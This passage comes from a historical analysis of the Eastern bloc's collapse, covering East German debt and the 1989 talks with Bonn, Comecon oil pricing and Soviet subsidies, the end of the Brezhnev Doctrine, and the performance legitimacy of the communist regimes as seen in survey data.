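Accounting methods caused further confusion. Judt explains that officials converted some trade into Valutamarks (VM) without allowing for the rise of the West German mark since 1962, and changed their conversion rates about once a year. In early 1982, they raised the value of a dollar from 1.80 to 2.40 VM. Hertle reports that this lifted the recorded debt to 30.5 billion VM, from 25.6 billion at the old rate. Such changes distort comparisons between years, but the match between the two gross figures suggests that they explain little of the gap in 1989.

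According to Mai, Schürer later withdrew the figure of 49 billion with regret and blamed restrictions on planners' access to information. This explanation is plausible for Schürer but less so for Schalck, who also signed the memorandum and controlled KoKo's secret funds. It is unclear why Schalck let the figure stand. He may have been keeping to the usual secrecy, or he may have thought a frightening total would help persuade the Politburo to make a deal with Bonn.

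### Was East Germany insolvent?

Mai calls the bankruptcy a legend. East Germany met its payments until the end, Western banks considered it creditworthy, and its assets were worth a year and a half of imports. GDP still grew by 2.1 per cent a year between 1986 and 1989, by the estimates Mai uses. Mai also quotes former Bundesbank president Karl Otto Pöhl, who said the regime fell because it was morally discredited and Gorbachev had withdrawn his support, not because of its debts. Mai is plainly defending East Germany's record, but Volze's study, which does not defend it, also concludes that no acute insolvency triggered or accompanied the upheaval of 1989.

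If every Western bank had refused to renew its loans to East Germany at the end of 1989, and exports had just paid for imports, the country's assets of 29 billion VM would have covered the debt falling due, about 18 billion VM a year, for about nineteen months. The true period would have been shorter, since some of the assets were trade credits and loans to other governments that East Germany could not have called in quickly. Still, even a complete credit stop would probably not have caused an immediate default.

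Net interest on the debt came to DM 23.6 billion over the 1980s, or about 2.4 billion a year. An annual surplus of that size would have held net debt steady, compared with the 8.5 billion that the memorandum implies for 1990. If the fall in living standards were proportional to the surplus, it would have been 7 or 8 per cent instead of 25 to 30 per cent. This would have been painful and politically risky, but less than a third of the fall in real wages that the Polish government imposed under martial law in 1982.

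East Germany's position was still weak. Its reserves consisted largely of borrowed money, and spending them would have alarmed the banks they were meant to reassure. Net debt was rising again, the surpluses had gone and the factories were wearing out. The country was not on the edge of bankruptcy in October 1989, but it was heading for a payments problem sometime in the 1990s unless it changed its policies or received more West German help.

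Judt points out that the corrected figures cannot explain the leaders' decisions, because the leaders acted on the figures they had. The mistaken figure of 49 billion is therefore part of the history of the collapse, even though it exaggerated the crisis. The error also makes it harder to attribute the collapse simply to debt, since a government with the same debt and honest accounts would have had more time and more choices.

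### Warnings and refusals in 1989

Hertle recounts that Schürer had already warned a small group of leaders on 16 May 1989 that the debt was growing by 500 million VM a month and that the country would be insolvent by 1991. Schürer wanted to cut consumption, but Krenz replied that the unity of economic and social policy had to continue, "because this is after all socialism in the GDR". The Politburo did not dare lower living standards five months before the state's fortieth anniversary.

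By autumn East Germany had even fewer options. Schürer and colleagues feared that if the country had to reschedule its debts, the IMF would dictate policy and demand privatisation and an end to subsidies. Hungary's dealings with the IMF suggest that they were right, at least about subsidies. Gorbachev offered no money. When Krenz visited Moscow on 1 November, Gorbachev advised him to tell East Germans, as gently as possible, that they had been living beyond their means.

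The remaining option was help from Bonn. In notes written before Honecker's fall on 17 October, Schürer had sketched a secret offer to make the Wall superfluous by 2000 in return for economic help. A later draft set the amount at 8 to 10 billion VM for at least seven or eight years. The memorandum itself mentioned only an extra 2 to 3 billion VM in financial credits, besides vaguely worded plans for joint projects. It ruled out reunification but suggested telling Bonn that cooperation could make the existing form of the border unnecessary before the end of the century. Someone struck out this passage by hand in the Politburo's working copy.

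Schürer nevertheless explained the idea to the Politburo on 31 October, during a week in which more than a million people demonstrated. In the speech, which Hertle quotes, he said that East Germany might still get economic concessions for such ideas, but would lose the initiative if demands came first from the streets or the factories.

### The talks with Bonn

Schalck had held a first informal talk with the West German government on 24 October. On 6 November he met Rudolf Seiters, who ran the chancellor's office, and Wolfgang Schäuble, the interior minister. According to *Conversation on GDR-FRG Economic Cooperation* (Schalck 1989), his record of the meeting for Krenz, East Germany sought up to 10 billion in long-term loans over two years, which new factories would repay from their earnings, and another DM 2–3 billion in credit from 1991.

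East Germany's most urgent request was for travel money. It was preparing to let its citizens visit the West but could not afford to supply them with Western currency. If 12.5 million people each exchanged East German marks for DM 300, the cost would be about DM 3.8 billion a year, nearly a third of the country's earnings from Western exports. Seiters suggested that West Germany might pay this amount into a fund if East Germany stopped requiring Western visitors to exchange a minimum sum. The East German marks that travelers exchanged would go into a second fund, under joint control, for projects such as new border crossings and environmental protection.

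Schäuble set out the political conditions. Much depended on Krenz's coming speech to the party's Central Committee, which had to make reform credible. Schäuble recommended changing the article of the constitution that gave the party its leading role, opening more border crossings and naming the officer responsible for police violence against demonstrators on 7 and 8 October. Any economic help would require East Germany to reduce its subsidies sharply. If Krenz did not address these issues, Kohl could not justify spending West German taxes on East Germany.

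Hertle reports that Seiters was blunter the next day, telling Schalck in confidence that Kohl required the party to give up its monopoly of power, allow independent parties and guarantee free elections. Kohl repeated the offer in parliament on 8 November, promising "a completely new dimension" of economic assistance in return.

In 1983 Bonn lent without demanding any change in how East Germany was governed, but by November 1989 it was asking the party to give up the power that the loans were supposed to protect. Debt explains little of this change, since East Germany's net debt was lower than in 1982. Mass protest, the emigration of tens of thousands of people after Hungary opened its border, and reforms in Poland and Hungary had all strengthened Bonn's bargaining position.

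The debt also affected the Wall's opening indirectly. On 7 November most of the Politburo still thought it too early to bring the whole travel law into force, partly because the talks about money were continuing, so the leaders asked officials to draft quick rules for permanent emigration alone. The officials added short visits on their own initiative, and Schabowski misread their text two days later. Kohl was in Poland that week, and the negotiations could not have resumed before 14 November. By then crowds had already opened the border, whose opening Schürer had hoped to trade for West German credit.

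### Debt as a restraint on violence

Hertle argues that the hope of West German credit made a violent crackdown much less attractive. The economists had told the Politburo that only Bonn could keep the state solvent. Shooting demonstrators would have ended any chance of a loan, leaving the regime with an angry population and, it believed, imminent bankruptcy.

Schäuble's demand for an account of the police violence in early October is good evidence that Bonn would have withheld help after a massacre of peaceful marchers, and so is the Western governments' refusal of credit to Poland after martial law. East Germany was asking for help from a government that would have had to defend the spending in parliament. Ordinary repression was evidently not enough to stop such help, because Bonn had guaranteed the loans of 1983 and 1984 to a state that shot people trying to cross its border. But a massacre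 in front of the world's press would have been much harder to overlook.

The timing limits how far debt can explain the leadership's restraint. The security forces let the Leipzig march of 9 October pass more than two weeks before Schalck's first talk with Bonn that month and three weeks before the Politburo discussed Schürer's memorandum. Some officials already knew how much the country owed, but the size of the crowd is a simpler explanation for the restraint that night. The debt argument is stronger for the following month, when members of the Politburo still privately considered martial law an option. Even then, it is inferred mainly from the leaders' situation, and they had other reasons for restraint, above all that they could no longer count on Soviet troops.

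## How Soviet economic and military support weakened

East German leaders sought help from Bonn in the autumn of 1989 because Moscow no longer offered the two kinds of support that had sustained the allied regimes. The Soviet Union had supplied energy and raw materials on easy terms, and it had threatened to invade if communist rule seemed in danger, a threat Soviet troops carried out in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The economic support began to shrink in 1975, more than ten years before the military guarantee did.

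### How Comecon priced oil

Most of the allies had few sources of oil besides the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *Eastern Europe's Oil Trade*, crude from other countries peaked in 1978 at less than 11 per cent of the oil they imported, excluding Romania, which had its own wells. They paid for Soviet oil mainly with machinery and other manufactured goods.

Until 1975 Comecon members fixed prices for five years at a time, at the average world price of the previous five years. After the oil-exporting countries quadrupled their price in 1973, the allies therefore went on paying a price based on the late 1960s. In 1975, the last year of the agreement, the Soviet government broke it and raised the price, as Asmus, Brown and Crane recount in *Soviet Foreign Policy and the Revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe*. From 1976 Comecon recalculated the price every year as a moving average:

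P(t) = [W(t−1) + W(t−2) + W(t−3) + W(t−4) + W(t−5)] / 5

Here P(t) is the Comecon price in year t, and W is the world price in each of the five years before it.

Suppose the world price has been $10 a barrel for years. It jumps to $30, stays there for five years, and then falls to $15.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World price, $ | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
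| Comecon price, $ | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 15 |

In the first year, an ally pays a third of the world price. It does not pay the full increase until year 6, when the world price halves, and from that year it pays more than the world price for five years.

Actual prices followed the rule closely. *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe* (Crane, 1988) gives them in roubles per tonne. The last column of the next table is a calculation of what the allies would have paid if Comecon had kept the old rule.

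| Roubles per tonne | World price | Price the allies paid | Price under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 63.5 | 33.8 | about 18 |
| 1976 | 70.2 | 37.1 | 35.7 |
| 1978 | 68.9 | 55.9 | 35.7 |
| 1980 | 159.7 | 74.7 | 35.7 |
| 1981 | 192.5 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| 1983 | 159.5 | 138.8 | 93.2 |

Grieveson and colleagues call the 1975 change to the oil-pricing rule a particularly grave policy mistake that exposed the allies to the full force of the energy crisis and triggered, or at least hastened, the system's collapse. An ally that bought the same amount of oil every year from 1976 to 1980 did pay 56 per cent more than it would have under the old rule. But "full force" is too strong, since the allies still paid less than half the world price in 1980. Keeping the old rule would also have caused trouble later, because the price would have jumped from about 36 to 93 roubles in 1981, just as Western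 banks were losing confidence in the region.

The allies felt the price increases long before Soviet prices reached world levels. NATO (1976) expected higher prices to add $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion a year to their import bill. According to the CIA's *USSR-Eastern Europe* (1986), between 1973 and 1980 the prices of their exports to the Soviet Union fell by almost 30 per cent relative to the prices of their imports, and by 1983 they had fallen by nearly 20 per cent more. By then the allies had to deliver roughly three-quarters more goods than in 1973 for the same Soviet supplies.

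The Soviet Union eased the burden on its six allies by letting them pay late. Its yearly trade surplus with them grew from 105 million roubles in 1974 to 3.2 billion in 1981, and it lent them the difference at about 3 per cent interest, when Western banks were charging several times as much. Some allies also resold Soviet oil in the West. Oil and oil products made up more than 60 per cent of Bulgaria's exports to developed Western countries in 1983. Crane reports that Bulgaria was the most heavily indebted ally in 1975, presumably relative to its exports, but a net hard-currency creditor in 1984. Soviet oil could therefore allow an ally to pay off its debts as well as avoid new borrowing.

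### The dispute over the subsidy

The Soviet Union was clearly selling oil cheaply, but economists disagreed about how much it lost on its trade as a whole. In a January 1982 Wall Street Journal article, *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies*, Vanous and Marrese rejected the charge that Moscow was exploiting its trade partners and argued that it was subsidising Poland.

According to Crane, they calculated separate dollar-rouble exchange rates for six groups of goods, such as fuels and machinery, and used these rates to revalue bloc trade in dollars. For example, if the Soviet Union sent an ally oil worth $100 in the West and received machines worth $60 there, but the trade accounts recorded both at the same number of roubles, the subsidy was $40. In 1984 dollars, their estimate of the total subsidy to the six allies rose from $2.5 billion in 1971 to a peak of $15.6 billion in 1981, then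 fell to $10.7 billion in 1984.

The size of the subsidy depends heavily on how the machines are valued. Oil has a world price, but there is none for a Bulgarian forklift truck that no Western firm would buy, so the economists had to decide how much to discount it. If the machines in the example were worth $80, the subsidy would be half as large.

Raimund Dietz of wiiw had reason to think the markdowns were too steep. They implied that the prices of Soviet exports had improved much more in trade with the allies than in trade with the West, which is implausible because oil and gas made up a larger share of Soviet exports to the West. Dietz's own estimate for 1978, which Asmus and colleagues reproduce, was well under half the higher one. Crane treats the higher figures as an upper bound, which seems right.

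Marrese and Vanous thought the Soviet Union used the subsidy to buy allegiance and paid most to the allies that gave the most political and military support. Crane objected that nobody could have run such a scheme, because negotiators set thousands of machinery prices one by one and neither government could have known the total subsidy that resulted. The estimates for Poland also fit this explanation poorly. They rose by only about $300 million in 1981, at the height of the Solidarity crisis, and fell by $600 million in 1982.

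Brada (1988), in *Interpreting the Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe*, offers a different explanation. When a group of countries trades mainly within itself, its internal prices reflect what the group has in abundance. The bloc had plenty of energy and little capital, so oil was cheap and machines were expensive, and members that imported oil and exported machines gained without anyone intending it. Trade within the European Community produced similar transfers. By Brada's figures, Denmark gained $249 per person from them, while Bulgaria gained about $58 per person each year from Soviet trade in the mid-1970s. Beckmann and Fidrmuc (2009), in *Oil Price Shock and Structural Changes in CMEA Trade*, lend some support to this explanation by finding that ordinary demand factors explain trade within Comecon surprisingly well.

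Crane tested Brada's argument using data from the six allies for 1970 to 1982. As the argument predicts, countries with more capital per worker received larger subsidies per head, and countries that produced more of their own energy received smaller ones. The test is not decisive, because the subsidy estimates depend on what each country traded. An ally that exported machines in exchange for oil would show a large subsidy whatever Moscow's motives were.

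Brada's argument explains the pattern of the subsidies better than it explains why the Soviet Union tolerated their size. Crane argues that Soviet leaders did so because they feared unrest, as economic grievances had helped set off nearly every crisis in the bloc. Higher prices for Soviet oil in the West made the cost bearable. During crises, Moscow used credit, which was much easier to control than thousands of prices. Its trade surplus with Poland rose from 102 million roubles in 1979 to 1.7 billion in 1981.

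The allies still had reason to feel exploited. The CIA calculated that between 1981 and 1985 they sent the Soviet Union nearly 20 billion roubles' worth of goods more than they received, measured at 1970 prices. At 1984 prices, when oil was much more expensive, the Soviet Union was the net giver. East European ministers saw a growing burden if they compared each year's deliveries with the previous year's, but Soviet planners who compared oil sales to Prague with those to Hamburg saw their own losses growing.

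### An empire that cost more than it brought in

In *The empire strikes back*, the political scientist Valerie Bunce (1985) argued that Eastern Europe had turned from an asset into a liability for Moscow. She listed ten things that an ideal empire would do for the Soviet Union, grouped under national security, economic gain and stability at home. The bloc came close to this ideal under Stalin. In the first years after the war, the Soviet Union took about as much capital out of the region as the United States put into Western Europe through the Marshall Plan. By the end of Leonid Brezhnev's rule in 1982, the bloc served only Soviet security and was a greater burden than before.

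Bunce traces the change to the way Stalin had built these states. Because the party controlled the whole economy, its hold on power came to depend on economic results, and from the mid-1950s it faced growing pressure to provide both fast growth and more consumption. The allied leaders depended on Moscow for raw materials, markets and political backing, so they passed the pressure on to it. In the late 1960s both sides hoped that trade with the West would relieve the pressure. Instead, the allies came to depend more on both Western and Soviet loans and markets.

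The argument predates the collapse, so hindsight did not shape it. But a government that values a buffer against invasion can consider an empire worth keeping even if it loses money, and in 1985 the Soviet government showed no sign of wanting to give up the Eastern bloc.

### The oil cuts of 1982 and the price fall of 1986

Moscow wanted to spend less on supporting the Eastern bloc. The Soviet economy was slowing, and officials said that the cost of extracting a tonne of oil had tripled in ten years as production moved east. The government had promised to keep oil deliveries to the bloc level from 1981 to 1985, but in 1982 it cut them from 80.1 million to 71.8 million tonnes so that it could sell more oil for hard currency. At that year's world price, the 8.3 million tonnes it withheld were worth about 1.5 billion roubles, or roughly $2 billion at the official exchange rate.

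The cut came in the year when Hungary and East Germany were struggling to avoid default. The cut to Poland, which was under martial law, was smaller. The CIA estimates it at about 6 per cent and Crane at only 1 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the region as a whole. The Soviet Union did little to replace the Western goods that its allies could no longer afford.

In October 1983 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Tikhonov, told the allies that Moscow would no longer tolerate large trade deficits. They would have to send better machinery, food and consumer goods, and help pay for developing Soviet oil and gas fields. By 1985 they had cut their joint deficit to 1.1 billion roubles. This meant sending more goods east while also trying to export more to the West to service their debts there.

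Then the world oil price collapsed. It had been about $28 a barrel in 1984, and in November 1986 the CIA assumed a price of $15 for that year and the rest of the decade. The allies were paying the equivalent of about $30, and under the moving average their price would fall only to about $18 by 1990.

The $30 figure overstates what the oil cost the allies because it uses the official exchange rate. In 1984 the Hungarian government paid its exporters 45 forints for every dollar they earned but only 26 for every rouble. At those rates, a "$30" barrel cost Hungary about as much as $14 or $15 of exports to the West. Soviet oil was therefore probably no more expensive than world oil in 1986, but it was no longer much cheaper, so the allies had less to lose by displeasing the Soviet Union.

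The CIA estimated that the fall would leave the Soviet Union $5.6 billion short in hard currency in 1986 and reduce the value of its energy exports to the allies by 22 billion roubles over five years. The agency expected the allies to run a surplus of 5 billion roubles in 1987 and to become Moscow's creditors soon afterwards. Trade did shift in the allies' favour, but more slowly than the CIA expected. The trade balances that Asmus and colleagues list add up to almost zero in 1987 and to an allied surplus of about 2.4 billion roubles in 1988.

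### The end of the military guarantee

After the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, Soviet leaders claimed that a threat to communist rule in one country concerned all communist countries and could justify intervention. Western writers called this the Brezhnev Doctrine. It protected the allied parties from their own people, but it also ruled out changes that might have made them more popular. Asmus and colleagues argue that by crushing reform from within the party, Moscow ensured that the next challenge would come from outside it.

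Gorbachev did not drop the doctrine when he took office in March 1985. That spring the Soviet Union pushed through a thirty-year renewal of the Warsaw Pact, although some allies wanted a shorter one. That summer he warned the allies' economic officials not to treat the market as a lifesaver and told them to think about the ship, "and the ship is socialism". In June 1986 he told the Polish party congress that any attempt to wrench a country out of the socialist community would threaten the whole postwar settlement and ultimately peace.

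The change began in private in May 1986, when Gorbachev told Soviet diplomats that nobody had given them the right to teach the allies. The main steps after that were as follows.

- **November 1986:** At a meeting of party leaders in Moscow, Gorbachev announced that relations would rest on equality. Soviet authors later described this as the turning point.
- **April 1987:** In Prague, Gorbachev said publicly that each party was responsible to its own people and had the right to settle its country's affairs.
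- **November 1987:** On the seventieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, he said that socialism had no single model against which to measure every country.
- **Spring 1988:** A joint statement with Yugoslavia renounced the use of force and recognised different paths to socialism.
- **July 1989:** At the Warsaw Pact summit in Bucharest, Gorbachev told the allied leaders that each party was completely independent in its internal affairs.

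None of these statements was an outright declaration that the Brezhnev Doctrine was dead. In the late summer of 1989 Evgenii Ambartsumov, a Soviet specialist on the region, said it was already buried and lacked only an official death certificate. Gorbachev had good reason to be vague, because a plain announcement might have brought down the governments he hoped would reform.

The new Soviet line was vague enough for each ally to interpret it as it wished. Hungarian and Polish reformers took it as permission to go ahead. In January 1989 Németh, the Hungarian prime minister, told party activists that reform was now mainly up to them. Conservatives concluded that they could do nothing. Kurt Hager, the East German party's chief ideologist, said that a neighbour's new wallpaper was no reason to repaper one's own home. In October 1988 hardliners in Prague forced out the prime minister, Lubomír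 Štrougal, who was the most reform-minded member of the leadership, and Moscow did not stop them.

Štrougal's fall is good evidence that the policy was sincere, since Gorbachev would have preferred Štrougal's side to win. But the policy also left the winners exposed, because a party that could ignore Soviet advice could no longer assume that Soviet troops would save it. That assumption had probably mattered more to these governments than cheap oil.

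### Economic necessity or political choice

Many accounts hold that the Soviet Union gave up its guarantee because it could no longer afford its empire. Gorbachev said in February 1988 that national income, excluding alcohol, had not grown in real terms in the twenty years before he took office. Most estimates of Soviet growth are higher, but his statement shows how bad he thought things were. According to Grieveson and colleagues, the former Soviet reformer Yegor Gaidar argued that the system could neither reform nor remain stable under the economic conditions of the 1970s and 1980s.

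Soviet leaders themselves also linked the economy to foreign policy. Gorbachev said in February 1987 that domestic needs determined the country's international policy more than ever. That June the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that diplomacy had to spare the country additional defence spending. To spend less on arms, the Soviet Union needed better relations with the West, and another invasion would have wrecked them. This is probably the strongest link between the economy and the Soviet military guarantee.

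The timing also partly fits. Oil prices fell early in 1986, and Gorbachev announced the new policy that November. However, he had already criticized the old policy in May, so soon after prices fell that lost revenue can hardly have been his main reason. The war in Afghanistan and the arms race had also been straining the budget for years.

One reason to attribute the weakening of Soviet support to political choice is that the same economic weakness had led to quite different policies. In 1983 Tikhonov demanded more from the allies, and in 1985 Gorbachev sought to bind them more closely to the Soviet economy. Even in November 1986, the CIA expected Moscow to respond to cheaper oil with a mixture of pressure and trade concessions.

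The bloc was also becoming cheaper for Moscow to support. By the highest estimates, the subsidy peaked in 1981, when the Soviet military guarantee was still in place, and had fallen by almost a third by 1984. It shrank further as world oil prices dropped. If cost had been the only consideration, Moscow would have had more reason to give up the bloc in 1981 than in 1989. The Soviet Union's ability to pay was also shrinking, which could still support the economic explanation, but this decline is hard to measure.

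Soviet policy toward the allies depended partly on who was general secretary. In June 1985 Pravda printed a pseudonymous attack on advocates of greater independence for the allies, probably written by Oleg Rakhmanin, a senior official in the department that dealt with those countries. Within weeks, Oleg Bogomolov, who directed the main Soviet institute for research on the socialist countries, published the opposite view. In 1986 Gorbachev retired Rakhmanin and replaced him with a reformer, Georgii Shakhnazarov. Both camps knew about the Soviet Union's economic troubles, and a different general secretary could have sided with Rakhmanin.

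Gorbachev also seems to have misjudged what he was giving up. Asmus and colleagues conclude that he believed socialism in Eastern Europe was sound enough to survive reform and even gain from it. They wrote before the Soviet archives opened and relied largely on speeches, in which a Soviet leader could hardly have said anything else. But his policy makes more sense if he believed it, since he still treated East Germany as a lasting state when the rest of the bloc was already rejecting communism. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich, whom Grieveson and colleagues quote, similarly described the Soviet Union as a viable economy with an overly optimistic ruler.

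Gorbachev's statement that economic problems had left him no alternative deserves some caution. By 1990 his opponents in Moscow were asking who had lost Eastern Europe, which gave him an interest in making that claim. Economic problems explain why he wanted a cheaper foreign policy and allies who could manage without Soviet help, but they explain less well why he ruled out force in advance. His belief that reformed communist parties could keep power without force probably explains much of what they leave unexplained.

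## How the regimes lost their claim to rule by results

Once Soviet troops no longer guaranteed their survival, the allied parties needed their own people to accept or at least tolerate their rule. They held no competitive elections, and most of them owed their position to the Soviet army. Many scholars thought their remaining claim to rule was *performance legitimacy*, which is acceptance of a government because it delivers material results, rather than because of elections, tradition or belief. The parties provided jobs, housing and a rising standard of living. If these scholars were right, slow growth and debt threatened the regimes directly. Surveys from East Germany suggest a looser connection between material conditions and loyalty. Young people's loyalty collapsed after 1986, several years after East Germans had been most dissatisfied with what was in the shops.

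### The social contract after Stalin

After Stalin died in 1953, communist governments relied less on mass terror and more on consumption. Scholars often describe the result as an unwritten social contract in which the state kept prices steady, guaranteed jobs and raised living standards, and people complied in return. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, basic goods might be scarce under this bargain, but people had to be able to afford them.

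Some leaders promised more than rising living standards. The New Republic recounts that in 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told US Vice President Richard Nixon that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in material abundance in less than a decade. After a promise like that, a government could raise living standards every year and still fall short if the United States stayed ahead.

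The contract is a metaphor, since nobody negotiated it and citizens could not refuse it. Scholars infer it largely from what governments did, such as withdrawing price rises when workers went on strike. This is good evidence of what leaders feared but weaker evidence of why ordinary people complied. *Sind wir ein Volk?* (Holtmann, Gabriel and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the early summer of 1990, East Germans most often named childcare as an achievement worth keeping, and only 9 per cent named the right to work. The mass layoffs had not yet begun, so many people may have taken jobs for granted.

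By the mid-1980s some Western scholars expected the contract to break down. Terry (1984) put faltering economic performance first among the strains on stability in Eastern Europe, ahead of the leadership changes due in Moscow and most allied capitals. In *Economic Performance and Communist Legitimacy*, Stephen White (1986) explained the reasoning behind such forecasts but rejected them. Democracies draw their legitimacy mostly from elections, whereas communist governments were widely thought to draw theirs from their economic record, which was getting worse. In one series White cites, Soviet growth fell from 7.1 per cent a year in the late 1960s to 3.2 per cent in 1981–84.

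White called predictions of a legitimacy crisis premature and probably misconceived, because communist governments could win support by consulting people more. He examined four ways of doing so: elections, recruitment into the party, participation through other organisations, and letters to officials and newspapers.

The article appeared in April 1986, less than four years before all six parties lost their monopoly of power. Yet the governments did try much of what White described. Hungary held elections in 1985 with at least two candidates in most constituencies. Poland asked voters to approve its economic programme in 1987, and later offered Solidarity a share of responsibility. White was right that the parties would not just wait for economic failure to bring them down, but he underrated the risk of consulting people who wanted them out of power.

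### The bind between creditors and consumers

Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year and receives another 2 from abroad on credit. It consumes 72 and invests 30. Then its creditors stop lending and require a net payment of 4, which leaves 96 for use at home. If consumption bears the whole cut of 6, it falls by 8 per cent, and the government undermines its justification for ruling. If investment bears the cut, it falls by 20 per cent, and the government gives up some of the growth that was supposed to raise consumption later.

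Several bloc governments protected consumption for as long as they could by spending less on machinery. More borrowing let them avoid choosing between the two. The historian Fritz Bartel makes this point in the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview *U.S. foreign policy, Cold War history, and history of capitalism* (2024), saying that one purpose of debt is to defer political conflict.

A democratic government faces the same economic constraints, but voters can replace it without replacing the political system. The British prime minister James Callaghan lost the 1979 election after a winter of strikes, and few people concluded that parliamentary democracy had failed. Voters in a one-party state had no such option. Each time the Polish party replaced its leader after strikes, the new leader came from the same party and had to calm the strikers with costly concessions.

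### Bartel's argument about broken promises

In *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022), Bartel argues that governments on both sides of the Cold War competed in the 1950s and 1960s to promise their people a better life. After the oil shock of 1973 neither side could keep its promises, and the contest became a race to break them. In his account, the West won because democracies could impose austerity and survive, while communist governments could not. Ironside (2024), in *The Politics of Breaking Promises Across the Iron Curtain*, summarises Bartel's explanation as the greater political legitimacy of democratic capitalism.

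In Bartel's view, Western leaders had two advantages. Elections gave a new government a mandate for painful measures and distance from earlier policy. Neoliberalism, which he treats as an ideology favouring markets and a smaller state role in providing security, gave leaders a justification for hardship. A communist party claimed to control the economy, so it could not easily blame the market when living standards fell.

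Much of Bartel's evidence consists of what officials told each other. Carolan (2024), in *How to break a promise*, describes several examples:

- **Britain:** *Stepping Stones*, a report written for Margaret Thatcher in 1977, recommended telling voters that they faced an uncomfortable future instead of promising them a rosy one.
- **Poland:** In 1979 Mieczysław Rakowski, a journalist who later advised Jaruzelski, proposed that the party enter a "partnership" with society. The Church and the trade unions would then share responsibility for the country's fate.
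- **Hungary:** In 1986 the central banker János Fekete told IMF officials that severe austerity harmed future growth. A year later Kádár told party colleagues that much of the talk of insolvency was exaggerated.

Damage adds evidence from Moscow and East Berlin. Gorbachev told the Soviet Politburo in 1986 that the Poles, who owed $30 billion, could hardly avoid dealing with the IMF. On the day the Berlin Wall opened, Schalck complained that the balance of payments was preventing the East German leadership from making necessary political decisions.

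Rakowski made his proposal before the strikes of 1980, which shows that the party did not invent the idea of sharing blame for austerity to explain its retreat in 1989. But he also supported martial law in 1981, so he evidently did not think partnership was the only way to govern a country in debt.

### Objections to the thesis

Some communist governments did impose austerity, including Poland under martial law, Hungary in 1979 and 1988, and Romania, which went further than either. Lane's (2024) review of the book *The Triumph of Broken Promises* also points to China, where the party broke promises to some of its people and kept power, and to Cuba, which survived sanctions and the energy crisis. Not every democracy followed Thatcher; France and Norway, for example, kept generous benefits. Lane raises these cases as open questions and otherwise praises the book, but they count against a simple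 division between democracies that could break promises and communist states that could not.

Many Polish voters were also willing to accept hardship. The economic programme lost the 1987 referendum, but 44 per cent of the whole electorate voted for it, a larger share than many democratic governments win.

In *Kevin Vallier on Fritz Bartel's The Triumph of Broken Promises*, the philosopher Kevin Vallier objects that mistaken expectations caused the trouble and the promises were a symptom. In his account, growth after the war was exceptionally fast, people came to expect it to continue, and politicians made promises to match. Vallier adds that all politicians promise too much, including ancient tyrants who claimed to control the weather.

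Bartel has not answered Vallier directly, but he told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that he chose the language of promises because these changes were more than economic and broke agreements that leaders had implicitly made with their citizens. This does not fully answer the objection, because an implicit agreement is hard to tell apart from a shared expectation. The distinction still matters for the bloc, because a party that plans the whole economy takes responsibility for the result in a way that an elected government does not.

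In another review of *The Triumph of Broken Promises*, Trecker argues that Bartel puts too much weight on credit, and that the main problem was that these economies could not make good use of imported technology. That fits the record of the Polish factories that Gierek built with Western loans. Trecker also denies that living standards in the West declined generally after the late 1970s. If that is right, Western governments faced an easier test, since none of them had to cut real wages as steeply as Poland did under martial law.

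Two other reviewers find the explanation of Western success unclear. Carolan notes that Bartel blames the failure of Rakowski's approach in the early 1980s on a lack of trust in the party, although a government that wants to avoid responsibility should not need much trust. Gunar Olsen, writing in Damage, thinks Western workers accepted austerity mainly because unemployment and defeated unions left them too weak to resist, not because neoliberal ideas had persuaded them.

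Poland's experience after 1989 supports Bartel's argument that elections let people punish a government for austerity without overturning the system. Trecker describes an American documentary from March 1990 in which a young Solidarity activist wanted the new government to hand power back to the communists so that they would take the blame. Polish voters did return the former communists to office in 1993, and democracy survived. Poland gives less support to Bartel's argument about ideology, because many of the people who put up with the reforms had plainly not come to believe in them.

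### What East Germans told researchers

If the regimes depended on performance, support for them should have fallen as their economies weakened. East Germany is a good test of this because two groups of researchers with opposite biases studied its people for about twenty years.

The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig, a state body founded in 1966, surveyed apprentices, young workers and students, who filled in anonymous questionnaires in groups. The samples ranged from 150 to several thousand people and did not represent all young people. The government kept the results secret until the autumn of 1989. Up to 1979 the institute asked respondents whether they were proud to be citizens of "our socialist state", and from 1983 whether they felt closely attached to East Germany. The table shows the percentage who agreed strongly or very strongly. The last column is for October 1988,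 except for the students' figure, which is for February 1989.

| | 1970 | 1975 | 1979 | 1983 | 1985 | 1986 | May 1988 | 1988–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentices | 41 | 57 | 40 | 46 | 51 | 48 | 28 | 18 |
| Young workers | 37 | 53 | 38 | 55 | 57 | 46 | 32 | 19 |
| Students | 43 | 66 | 51 | 70 | 70 | 68 | 52 | 34 |

Michael Hofmann attributes the peak of 1975 to political liberalisation and better living conditions, which is what one would expect if legitimacy depended on performance. The change of wording makes the recovery between 1979 and 1983 uncertain, but it cannot explain the collapse after 1986.

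Belief in the official ideology had faded earlier. In 1975, 46 per cent of apprentices identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism. By 1985, in a sample of young men, only 14 per cent did, although about half of apprentices still felt strongly attached to the country. Their attachment evidently did not depend on doctrine. It may have rested on living standards, which were higher than elsewhere in the bloc, but ordinary patriotism would also explain it.

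Because the West German polling firm Infratest could not interview East Germans directly, it asked West Germans who had visited East Germany to describe the views of one person they had talked to privately. It conducted some 27,000 such interviews between 1968 and 1989. Holtmann and colleagues report that declared opponents of the system grew to about 30 per cent of the population by the early 1980s, roughly as many as its supporters. The largest group had adapted or resigned itself. In 1989 the opponents rose to nearly 40 per cent, and the supporters fell by ten percentage points to about 13 per cent.

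### What such answers are worth

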